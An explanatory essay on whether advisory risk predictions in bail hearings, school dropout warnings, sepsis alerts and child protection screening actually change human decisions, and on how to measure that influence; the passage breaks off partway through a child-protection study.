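# Do algorithmic predictions improve human decisions or only justify them?

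## What an advisory prediction can do to a decision

An advisory tool gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case, and the person then makes the decision. A judge sees an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A child protection worker sees a risk score for a family that a neighbour has reported. Hospitals use similar tools to predict which patients may deteriorate, schools to predict which pupils may drop out, and employers to predict which applicants may do well in a job. People often call this arrangement a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must make or approve the decision.

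Institutions adopt predictive tools hoping to make better decisions. Sceptics suspect that the tools mostly give people respectable reasons for decisions they have already made, or that busy staff approve whatever the tool suggests. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know where the prediction enters the decision. A bail hearing is a useful example because its steps are short and distinct.

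### One bail hearing

In the United States, a person who has been arrested comes before a judge within a few days for a first hearing. The judge decides whether to release the person until the case is over, and on what conditions. The judge mainly considers the risk that the person will fail to return to court or will commit a new crime in the meantime.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, described how this works in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they ran a randomised trial of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Suppose that police there arrest a man of 22 for theft. He has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour, and last year he missed a hearing, after which the court issued a warrant. (The man is invented; the procedure is real.)

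An employee of the clerk's office first looks up the defendant in online court records and fills in nine factors: his age, whether the present charge is violent, whether he already had a charge pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The factors do not include race or gender. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows only adult criminal and court records and forbids using anything the defendant reports about himself. A missed hearing counts if the court responded with something like a warrant, but not if it withdrew the warrant the same day.

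The tool then produces a score, which estimates how likely an outcome is, as a probability or a rank. APPR, the organisation that trains courts to use the PSA, explains the arithmetic in its guide *How the PSA Works*. Each factor carries points, and the tool adds them up separately for three outcomes: failure to appear, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. For the man in our example, the missed hearing adds points to the first two totals, his age affects only the second, and his old conviction adds points to all three. The tool converts the first two totals into ranks from 1 to 6, where a lower rank means a lower estimated risk, and the third into a "violence flag" that is present or absent. A rank of 4 places him on a scale based on how earlier people with similar records behaved; it does not mean a 40% chance of the outcome. The developers used about 750,000 cases from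 roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

The PSA, as APPR explains, does not recommend release or detention. Local officials have to write a separate table that matches scores to conditions of release. Dane County called its version the Decision Making Framework, and it combined the three scores with other considerations to produce a recommendation. Most recommendations come from applying a cut-off to a score, and data cannot settle where the cut-off belongs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in the courts, call the choice normative because a lower threshold catches more of the people who will do something wrong but also marks as risky more of those who would not. Two counties could therefore agree on our man's score and recommend different things. In practice, it is easy to confuse the score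 with the recommendation because they usually arrive together. The *PSA Scoring App*, which automates the scoring, also includes the local table of conditions, and in Dane County the clerks handed over one printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them.

The judge then decides, using the printout and other information about the case. A police officer has sworn an affidavit about the arrest. The defence lawyer may mention how long the man has lived in the county and that he started a job last month, and the prosecutor may add something about the incident. Relevant facts that are available to the decision-maker but not to the tool are called private information. The judge may accept the recommendation, modify it or ignore it, and any decision that departs from it is an override. In the simplest version, the judge chooses between a signature bond, under which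 the man promises to return and pays nothing, and a cash bond, under which he must deposit money to be released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, cautions that this choice does not settle whether he goes free while his case is pending.

Pretrial hearings leave little time for deliberation. Esthappan (2024) studied them in four large American criminal courts in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Staff reported that hearings lasted from 30 seconds to fifteen minutes, and their most common answer was five minutes.

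Finally, the score may be among the reasons the judge states before ruling. People in the courtroom then learn how the judge explains the order, but not whether the order would have been different without the score.

### Why the formula became an adviser

The case for using formulas is nearly a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, counting how many of 21 factors were favourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists judged the same men. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success, much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical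 Versus Statistical Prediction* and found that the statistical method did as well as the experts or better in practically all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had reviewed 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly more accurate in 8. ("Clearly" meant a gap such as 60% correct against 50%.) In most of the studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formula's average advantage at only about 10%, and found it substantially more accurate in between 33% and 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

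Institutions adopted the formulas but kept a person in charge. Imai and colleagues mention the wish to preserve human agency and accountability, and the limits of the evidence provide another respectable argument. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that it scores predictions only on average. A bail decision meets these conditions only in part. The defendant either returns to court or does not, but his new job is in no database, and the judge must give him a ruling that is lawful in his own case. Most advisory tools are therefore meant to achieve complementarity, in which the person and the tool together do better than either does alone. The tool would weigh the recorded facts the same way every time, and the person would supply what the records lack.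 Meehl's comparisons cannot show whether this happens, because they compared experts with formulas and did not test what experts do when they can see the formula's prediction.

### The possible results of showing advice

Meehl rejected the reply "we use both". If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, Grove and Meehl argue, nobody can both admit and reject him. They are right that one side has to give way, but that doesn't mean the committee will overrule the equation in the wrong cases. Whether it does is an empirical question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate this question from two that people often confuse with it, whether a tool predicts well and whether it predicts better than judges. A tool may predict well but no better than judges, and one that predicts better may still not improve any decision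 when judges use it as advice.

What can happen, then, when the judge in Dane County gets the printout? Suppose that it recommends a signature bond for our man.

| Result | Order without the printout | Order with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes for the better | Cash bond of $500, which he cannot pay | Signature bond; he comes back to court and commits no crime |
| The decision changes for the worse | Cash bond of $500, which he pays and comes back to recover | Signature bond; he does not come back |
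| No change, and the judge ignores the score | Cash bond of $500 | Cash bond of $500, with no mention of the score |
| No change, and the judge cites the score | Signature bond | Signature bond, "because the assessment shows a low risk" |
| The tool in effect decides | Whatever the judge would have made of the file | Signature bond, because the printout recommends it and the judge does not look further |

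In the first two rows, the printout changes the order from a cash bond to a signature bond. To know whether that was an improvement, we would have to compare what the man does under the signature bond with what he would have done under the cash bond, and the court can observe only the first. If he returns, he might have returned under the cash bond too, in which case the gain is that he kept his money or stayed out of jail. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. A tool can also make a decision better in one way and worse in another, since Imai and colleagues take the judge's aim to be both preventing new crimes and missed hearings and avoiding needlessly harsh orders.

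In the third and fourth rows, the printout has no effect on the order. The fourth is justificatory use, citing a score as a reason for a decision that would have been the same without it. A table of bail orders would not distinguish the two rows, and it could easily make the tool look successful or unsuccessful in both, even though it affected neither order. Agreement, the share of decisions that match the advice, is high whenever judges would usually have made the recommended decision anyway. In the first 1,891 cases of the Dane County trial, about three-quarters of the orders were signature bonds, so a printout that recommended a signature bond in every case would have matched the court's order about three times in four. Influence is the change in decisions caused by showing the advice, compared with the same cases without it, and that printout could have had no influence.

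A judge may also respond differently from one case to the next, following the recommendation when it fits an opinion already formed and discounting it when it does not, a pattern called selective adherence. The judge then agrees with many recommendations and can cite them as plausible reasons for a decision, but discounts them in the cases where they might have corrected a mistake.

In the last row, the judge's signature lends authority to the tool's choice, the reverse of the fourth row, where the score lends authority to the judge's. This can happen through automation bias, the habit of accepting a tool's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Automation bias is an obvious concern in five-minute hearings. The order may still be a good one, and if the tool predicts better than the judge, signing orders unread could even raise the average quality of decisions. But the local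 officials who set the cut-off have then decided the case without hearing about the new job, and the defendant has had a human decision in name only, which matters wherever the law requires a real one.

A tool can therefore both improve decisions and justify them. In a made-up example of 100 hearings, the printout changes 12 orders, 8 for the better and 4 for the worse, and the judge cites the score in 50 of the 88 hearings where the order would have been the same anyway. The tool has improved decisions by a net four in a hundred, if all errors weigh the same, and has served as justification in half of all hearings. Someone who read only the transcripts would think it very influential, while someone who compared only the totals for each kind of bond might think it had no effect, if changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Within a single case, the first kind of justification rules out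 improvement, because by definition the order would have been the same. The reversed kind does not, because an unread recommendation can still be an improvement.

### Which tools the evidence concerns

Most of the field research is about tools like the PSA. Esthappan cites a count that found pretrial risk tools in statewide use in eleven American states and in 228 counties elsewhere, and the most common are regression models whose inputs analysts chose beforehand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that such models are also the most common across criminal justice. The PSA's weights appear to be rounded figures from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of the dispute over racial bias, seems to behave much like a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working crime-prediction system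 that used more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

Language models give advice as text, often with reasons, and the user can argue with it, whereas a PSA score is a number that any clerk can recompute from the same records. The evidence on language models is newer, and much of it comes from experiments on written cases rather than from years of real decisions. Findings about how judges treat the PSA's six-point scale may carry over to advice that includes its own justification, but that needs testing.

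## Checking beforehand whether a prediction could help

Some predictions cannot improve a decision however accurate they are, and an institution can often find this out before it buys the tool. A school might want software to predict which 14-year-olds will leave without a diploma. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless somebody then acts, for example by arranging tutoring or financial support.

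Five conditions have to hold before the software can help. First, the decision has to depend on the predicted event. Dropout risk is relevant if a counsellor is deciding who gets a tutor, but it is little help if she is deciding whether a particular pupil needs a tutor or a doctor. Second, the prediction has to add something to what she already knows. A list of ten pupils she would have named herself adds nothing. Third, the prediction has to arrive while there is still time to act. Fourth, there has to be an action that works. Fifth, the school needs the capacity to take that action, because a list of 60 pupils is of limited use to a school with one part-time tutor.

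### High risk and high benefit

An action that works on average may not work best for the people at highest risk. For example, a school might have 100 mentoring places and two groups of 100 pupils. In group A, 40% would drop out without a mentor and 38% with one, so giving the places to group A would prevent 2 dropouts. In group B, mentoring would cut the risk from 15% to 8% and prevent 7. A perfectly accurate risk score would rank all of group A first, so a school that followed it would prevent 5 fewer dropouts than if it had mentored group B.

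The benefit of helping a pupil is the difference between two probabilities:

benefit = P(dropout without help) − P(dropout with help)

A risk score estimates only the first of them. How much the error matters depends on how many places there are:

| Places | Dropouts prevented, highest risk first | Dropouts prevented, highest benefit first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 7 |
| 200 | 9 | 9 |

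A prediction is most useful when the school has enough mentoring places to make a difference but too few for every student. A ranking can't help anyone if there are no places, and the school doesn't need one if it has 200, because it can mentor everyone.

In bail decisions, detaining the riskiest defendants prevents the most missed hearings, because detention keeps nearly anyone from missing one, though it does the defendants serious harm. Mentoring, counselling and home visits do not work so reliably, and whatever puts someone at high risk may also make the help fail. Education Week (2024) reported a study of a warning system in one large school district. After the system flagged chronically absent pupils, those from higher-income families attended more, but those from lower-income families did not. The researcher, Canbolat, suggested that poorer pupils more often had to work or look after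 siblings, or had no stable housing or transport, problems that a call from school does not solve.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares choosing people by predicted risk with choosing them by predicted benefit. It uses data from five randomised trials, covering grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice remedy for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but benefit varied a great deal among people with the same risk, and in the job training trial it barely rose with risk. Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, though the margins of error overlapped in every trial. The trial of small classes was the only one in which choosing by predicted benefit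 clearly did better than choosing by risk.

That result is weaker than the mentoring example would suggest because benefit is harder to estimate than risk. Schools can estimate risk from years of records on who dropped out. To estimate benefit, they need to know how similar pupils fare with and without help, but they observe each pupil only with help or only without it. When Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the actual outcomes in advance, which no real model could have, choosing by benefit did better than choosing by risk in all five trials. Benefit is therefore the better target in principle, but most institutions don't have the data to predict it for individuals. They can still check whether the action has ever worked for people like those at the top of the list.

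An institution may also prefer to help those who are worst off, even if it prevents fewer bad outcomes. To justify that in the mentoring example, it would have to count preventing one dropout in group A as worth preventing at least three and a half in group B. Sharma and Wilder found that where choosing by benefit worked at all, choosing by risk usually came out ahead only once people at high risk counted about four and a half times as much as people at low risk. Some people will think that weighting reasonable, but it is a moral choice, and a school that works down a list of scores has made it without noticing.

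### School dropout warnings

In a federal survey for the 2014–15 school year, 52% of respondents said they had an early warning system, a tool that flags pupils at risk of not graduating. One of the best documented is Wisconsin's, which ran from 2012 to 2023. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Wisconsin's system was more elaborate than the bail score described above. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, and combined machine-learning methods that build a prediction from many small decision trees. Each year it estimated the chance that a pupil in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label.

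The scores were fairly accurate. Among about 215,000 pupils scored in grade 8, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. Given one pupil who graduated and one who did not, the score ranked them correctly about 80% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores of around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore have reached these White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk.

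Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels affected graduation using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and gave the high-risk label if the total was still below 0.785. Pupils with totals of 0.784 and 0.786 are practically alike, but only the first group gets the label. If the label brings help that works, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. The estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, it was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

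The data are compatible with no effect but also with an increase of 5 points, so they don't prove that the system failed. An increase of that size would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also doesn't measure effects on pupils far from the cut-off. A counsellor who looked at the scores as well as the labels might have treated pupils just above and just below the cut-off alike, which would hide a real effect.

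Little is known about what the schools did with the scores. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. The state advised them to start with the high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe what to do for those pupils or systematically collect data on what schools did. No one therefore checked whether an effective action existed, and it was impossible to tell from eleven years of scores.

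Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average test results, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils whom neither model had seen. Of the 11% whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-level model picked. Many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time, so a programme that raised each pupil's chances by 5 points would have added about as many graduates either way. Five schools, out of more than 500, accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and the state could identify those schools without machine learning.

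The argument assumes that help benefits all pupils equally, except those already almost certain to graduate. The data showed no evidence against this assumption, but the margins of error were so wide that such evidence would have been hard to detect. Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places less segregated by income or otherwise unlike Wisconsin. The argument still provides a useful test. A tool has to improve on the simplest list the institution could have made without it, and by enough to change outcomes.

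In randomised trials, school warning systems have shown more promise for improving attendance than for improving later outcomes. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, published a trial of 73 Midwestern schools with more than 37,000 pupils, in which about half the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had less chronic absence and, as THE Journal (2017) reported, fewer course failures, even though many had not used the system fully. Perdomo and colleagues note that suspensions and low grade averages did not change. The pupils were in grades 9 and 10, so graduation was still years away. The schools received guidance and support along with the warnings, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

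In Montana, Clausen and colleagues found that graduation rates improved in schools that used the state's warning system intensively, compared with schools that did not adopt it. But leaders at the intensive users also put more emphasis on relationships with pupils and on staff training, which might have raised graduation rates without the system's scores.

### Hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks like a much better case for prediction. Hospitals have effective treatments, mainly antibiotics and fluids, and delaying them is dangerous. But an alert may contain nothing new to the staff, or may come too late to help.

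The Epic Sepsis Model is the standard cautionary example in this field. The medical records company Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, far below what the company had reported. The model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not identify its onset in a way that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she learns nothing new from a warning based on that order.

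More than 100 organisations still used that model in August 2025, although Epic had released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. The researchers also measured whether alerts came before staff suspected sepsis, using the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign of suspicion. The median lead of correct alerts over that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At the hospital in Oregon, however, at least a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than the order.

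So the new version probably does give staff some information, often in time to use it, but many of its alerts are false. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Like many such studies, this one did not test whether patients did better. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of research in emergency care, only 3 of 11 studies examined treatment or outcomes as well as accuracy.

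The most impressive figures on deaths come from studies without randomisation. TREWS, a machine-learning alert, monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). All these patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the responses were not randomised. Clinicians may confirm faster when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is quiet, and such patients may do better anyway.

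The COMPOSER study compared emergency care before and after a deep-learning alert to nurses went live. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and adherence to the recommended package of treatments rose by 5 points. Changes in staffing, training or the mix of patients between the two periods could also explain these improvements.

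Randomised trials mostly show smaller, earlier effects. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients at a single American hospital, where a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). In a Thai hospital that randomised groups of patients, an alert raised the share who had antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, because most patients were already getting prompt treatment and there was less room for improvement.

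In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues alternated weeks with and without automated alerts for a year. The schedule was not strictly random, since anyone could predict which kind of week came next. Staff followed the guidelines more often in the alert weeks. Mortality was the same, but the trial was too small to determine whether the alerts affected deaths.

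The largest trial found an effect on deaths from an alert that involved hardly any prediction. Between 2019 and 2021, Saudi researchers switched on a sepsis alert in 45 hospital wards, in random order, covering about 60,000 adults. According to NEJM Clinician, the alert went to the nurse and the doctor, who had to acknowledge it, whenever a patient met two of three bedside criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were lower with the alert than without, and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) adds that flagged patients were more likely to have lactate tests and fluids. Covid-19 arrived during the trial, which is a good reason to have randomised the order. Critical Care Reviews cautions that hospitals should weigh even a worthwhile gain against the harm from unnecessary antibiotics and false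 alarms.

Care can improve without a detectable improvement in outcomes, as in a trial from June 2026. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison, Quintero and colleagues, 2026) tested using language models to give doctors prompt feedback on whether their treatment had met the federal standard for sepsis. The models assessed past care rather than predicting anything. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena, but the trial had only 301 patients and found no significant difference in intensive care admissions or in deaths within 30 days.

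### Saving time and directing attention

Defenders of these tools often reply that a prediction may help even if staff could have worked it out themselves, because they have not had time to do so. The Saudi result supports this. Nurses already measure the three signs in the Saudi checklist. In Wisconsin, counsellors used the scores mainly to sort pupils entering grade 9. A counsellor with 400 files could find the struggling pupils by reading every file, but a list lets her spend that time talking to those pupils.

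This is a good reply, and it means that "adds to what staff know" has to refer to what they know when they decide. But it can also excuse almost any tool unless someone checks how staff use their time. Alerts take up attention as well as directing it. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each of Epic's alerts, finding one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours takes about 1¾ to 3 hours of nursing time. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, which cuts the total but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Some alerts also come too late to direct anyone. In *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference abstract covering 7,084 emergency patients, 22% of the alerts came after the first antibiotic order, and the alert did not speed up ordering overall. Finding out whether redirected attention protects the people it is meant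 for requires a trial like the one Grimon and Mills ran in child protection.

### Questions to ask before adoption

An institution can answer most of these questions from its own records, or by running the tool for a few weeks without showing staff the scores.

- What will staff do for a person with a high score that they would not do for the same person without one? If nobody can say, there is no reason to expect better outcomes.
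- Which people would staff have picked themselves? They should write down their own list before they see the tool's. The institution should then make a third list with a crude rule, such as poor attendance or the school's graduation rate, and see how much the tool adds to either.
- How many of the flags come before staff have already acted, and by how long?
- Has the planned action worked for people like those the tool flags? An average effect among everyone who took part in a programme does not settle this.
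- How many people will the tool flag, and how many can the institution help? Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so a label that covers 11% of them means some 7,000 pupils a year.
- Who will check the false alarms, and what work will they give up to do it?
- Can the institution introduce the tool in random order? If it cannot install the tool everywhere at once, it can draw lots for which wards, schools or offices go first, and the ones still waiting will serve as the comparison.

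## Measuring whether the tool changes decisions

The easiest thing to count is how often staff follow a tool's advice, but this agreement rate doesn't measure how much the tool changes their decisions. Suppose a court decides 1,000 bail cases with a tool, and 870 of the orders match its recommendation. If the judges would have made 850 of those orders anyway, the tool produced a net change of only 20. Another court could have the same 87% agreement rate on 1,000 cases, even though its judges would have matched the advice in 400 without the tool, a net change of 470.

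Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out within the net figure:

| | Order matches the advice with the tool | Order departs from it with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have matched without the tool | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Would have departed without the tool | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

In this example, the tool changed 100 orders. In 60 cases, the judge switched to the recommended order. In the other 40, she would have made the recommended order without the tool but made a different one after seeing the printout, perhaps because the criminal history on it alarmed her. The same totals, 850 orders matching the recommendation without the tool and 870 with it, could result from anywhere between 20 and 280 changed orders.

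*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls the 60 decisions "yielding" and the 40 "contrarian". Nobody can count them directly, because no judge decides the same case both with and without the tool. To estimate the number of yielding decisions, Wang and Baiocchi have to assume that none were contrarian, which in this example would give 20 instead of 60.

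Even the 850 is unknown unless the tool ran in some cases without the judge seeing the result. The software can store its recommendation in those cases so that researchers can compare it with the judge's order later. With 1,000 orders in each group, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 3 points either way. The court would need roughly 4,700 cases in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference.

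### Four ways to make the comparison

The most direct method is to show the judge the score in a randomly chosen half of cases, as the Dane County trial did. A strict judge does not distort the result, because her cases fall into both groups, and the method works even with a single judge. It assumes that her decision in one case does not depend on the scores she saw in earlier ones, which is false if she learns from the tool. If the tool's printouts persuade her that a missed hearing from five years ago matters less than she thought, she will probably apply that lesson even to defendants for whom she has no printout. Her decisions then change in both groups, and the difference between the groups understates the tool's effect.

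Randomly assigning the tool to decision-makers avoids this, because some people always have it and others never do. The comparison works only if the groups see similar cases and do not affect each other. But colleagues talk, and doctors with an alert may fill intensive care beds that doctors without it would have used. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole courts or hospitals, but then they have fewer units to compare. Small numbers are already a problem when researchers randomise individuals. With six judges, for example, the three strictest could end up in the same group. In 274 recent trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decision-makers was about 100 where researchers randomised decision-makers and 28 where they randomised cases.

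An institution that wants everyone to have the tool can still introduce it in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their sepsis alert, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. Staff on the waiting wards may hear about the alert and start checking for sepsis more carefully, which would distort the comparison. If managers let the keenest wards go first instead of choosing at random, the comparison partly measures keenness. The comparison can last only until the final ward gets the alert.

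Without randomisation, researchers can compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin. Because staff have the tool on both sides, this measures only the influence of the label or recommendation that changes at the cut-off. As in Wisconsin, it can therefore miss a response to the scores themselves, or to cases far from the cut-off. The cases on either side also have to be otherwise alike, which they won't be if a clerk can change a score to move a case across the cut-off.

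### What repeated use does to the measurement

All these designs become harder to interpret when people change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the tool was gone, although every trial had some users who saw the tool more than once. (This was a rapid review. An AI tool did the first round of searching and data extraction, and Wang checked and often corrected the data.)

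They separate four effects. They define them by the outcomes for the people affected, but the same subtractions work for decisions. Suppose that we could observe similar judges in four situations after a year, with these invented figures:

| Situation | Orders that match the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The judge has never had the tool | 80% |
| The judge sees the tool for the first time today | 90% |
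| The judge has had the tool all year | 84% |
| The judge has had the tool all year, but the court hides it today | 83% |

The immediate effect is the 10-point rise when a judge first sees the tool. The habituation effect is the 6-point fall from first use to regular use. Their sum is the global effect, the 4-point rise the court gets from giving everyone the tool all the time. The "skilling" effect is the 3 points that remain when the tool is gone, because the judge has learned from it. If this court now began hiding the tool in random cases, it would compare 84% with 83% and put the tool's influence at 1 point instead of the true 4.

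Random access by case can mislead even if nobody carries a lesson over, because people who see the tool half the time develop only half the habit. Wang and Baiocchi model a user who becomes more deferential with practice. When the advice is on the screen, the model is in essence:

chance of agreement = a + b + c × E

Here a is the chance of agreement without the advice, b is the effect of seeing it now, c is the effect of habit, and E is a running average of past exposure, from 0 to 1. If b is 10 points and c is 20, then in a long trial that shows the advice in half of the cases, E is about one half and the measured influence is 20 points. After full adoption, E approaches 1 and the influence approaches 30 points. For simplicity, their worked examples set the skilling effect to zero. If users also became more inclined to agree in cases without the tool, the trial's estimate would be even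 lower.

Their remedy is a "stepped double wedge", in which some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, some start at different dates and some stop at different dates. Those who stop provide the fourth row of the table, which ordinary staggered introduction never produces. The design needs a very large trial. In their simulations of growing deference, it estimated the average effect more accurately than randomizing access by case only when the trial had more than about 175 decision-makers if habit was strong, or more than about 3,700 if it was weak. Hospital systems might be able to enroll the smaller number, but hardly any court could.

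### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson published a study of the results in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. The rise was larger for defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

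This is a comparison over time, and no Kentucky courts could serve as a control because the requirement took effect statewide at once. The reform also made a particular recommendation the default for some scores, a feature that Albright later studied, so the 13 points reflect the whole reform rather than the scores alone. The larger rise among lower-risk defendants still suggests that the assessments mattered, because a general push to empty the jails would not obviously have favoured that group.

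It is harder to say why the increase faded. The defendants, the charges or the pressure on jails may have changed over the years, and the totals would look the same if those changes had caused the decline. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy told The Intercept that judges were overriding the tool, which fits Stevenson's explanation. But a judge who overrides the tool in half of her cases may still be following it in many where she would once have set bail, so frequent disagreement doesn't mean the tool has little effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

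### Child protection in the morning and the afternoon

A software limitation in a large county in the western United States created something close to an experiment. From December 2021, child protection staff could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to estimate the tool's influence. Vaithianathan co-led the team that built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the best-known American tool of this kind, and wrote the methodology report for another in Douglas County. Her work developing such tools is a reason to read the study closely, though a developer has little to gain from reporting small effects.

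At each meeting, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers have an hour to review as many as four reports of abuse or neglect. They can close a report, send the family to an informal assessment, or open a formal investigation. The score runs from 1 to 20, with a colour from green to red, and estimates the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. It comes from a regression model with 460 inputs, mostly about the family's history with the agency. None of the inputs comes from the new report, so the staff always have some information that the model lacks.

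Haim and Vaithianathan had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, one for each child named in each report, but their main estimates use only 6,845 to 22,804. In the abstract, they describe a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But they write in the limitations that they could not use this design, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period before and after the launch.

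The study therefore depends on morning and afternoon cases being alike after statistical adjustment, and there is reason to doubt they were. After the launch, teams accepted 48% of reports for assessment or investigation in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, although the average risk score was the same. This 11-point gap is in the opposite direction to the reduction the study attributes to the tool, and nobody knows how much of it existed before the launch. Teams also passed some unfinished morning cases to the afternoon on quieter days.

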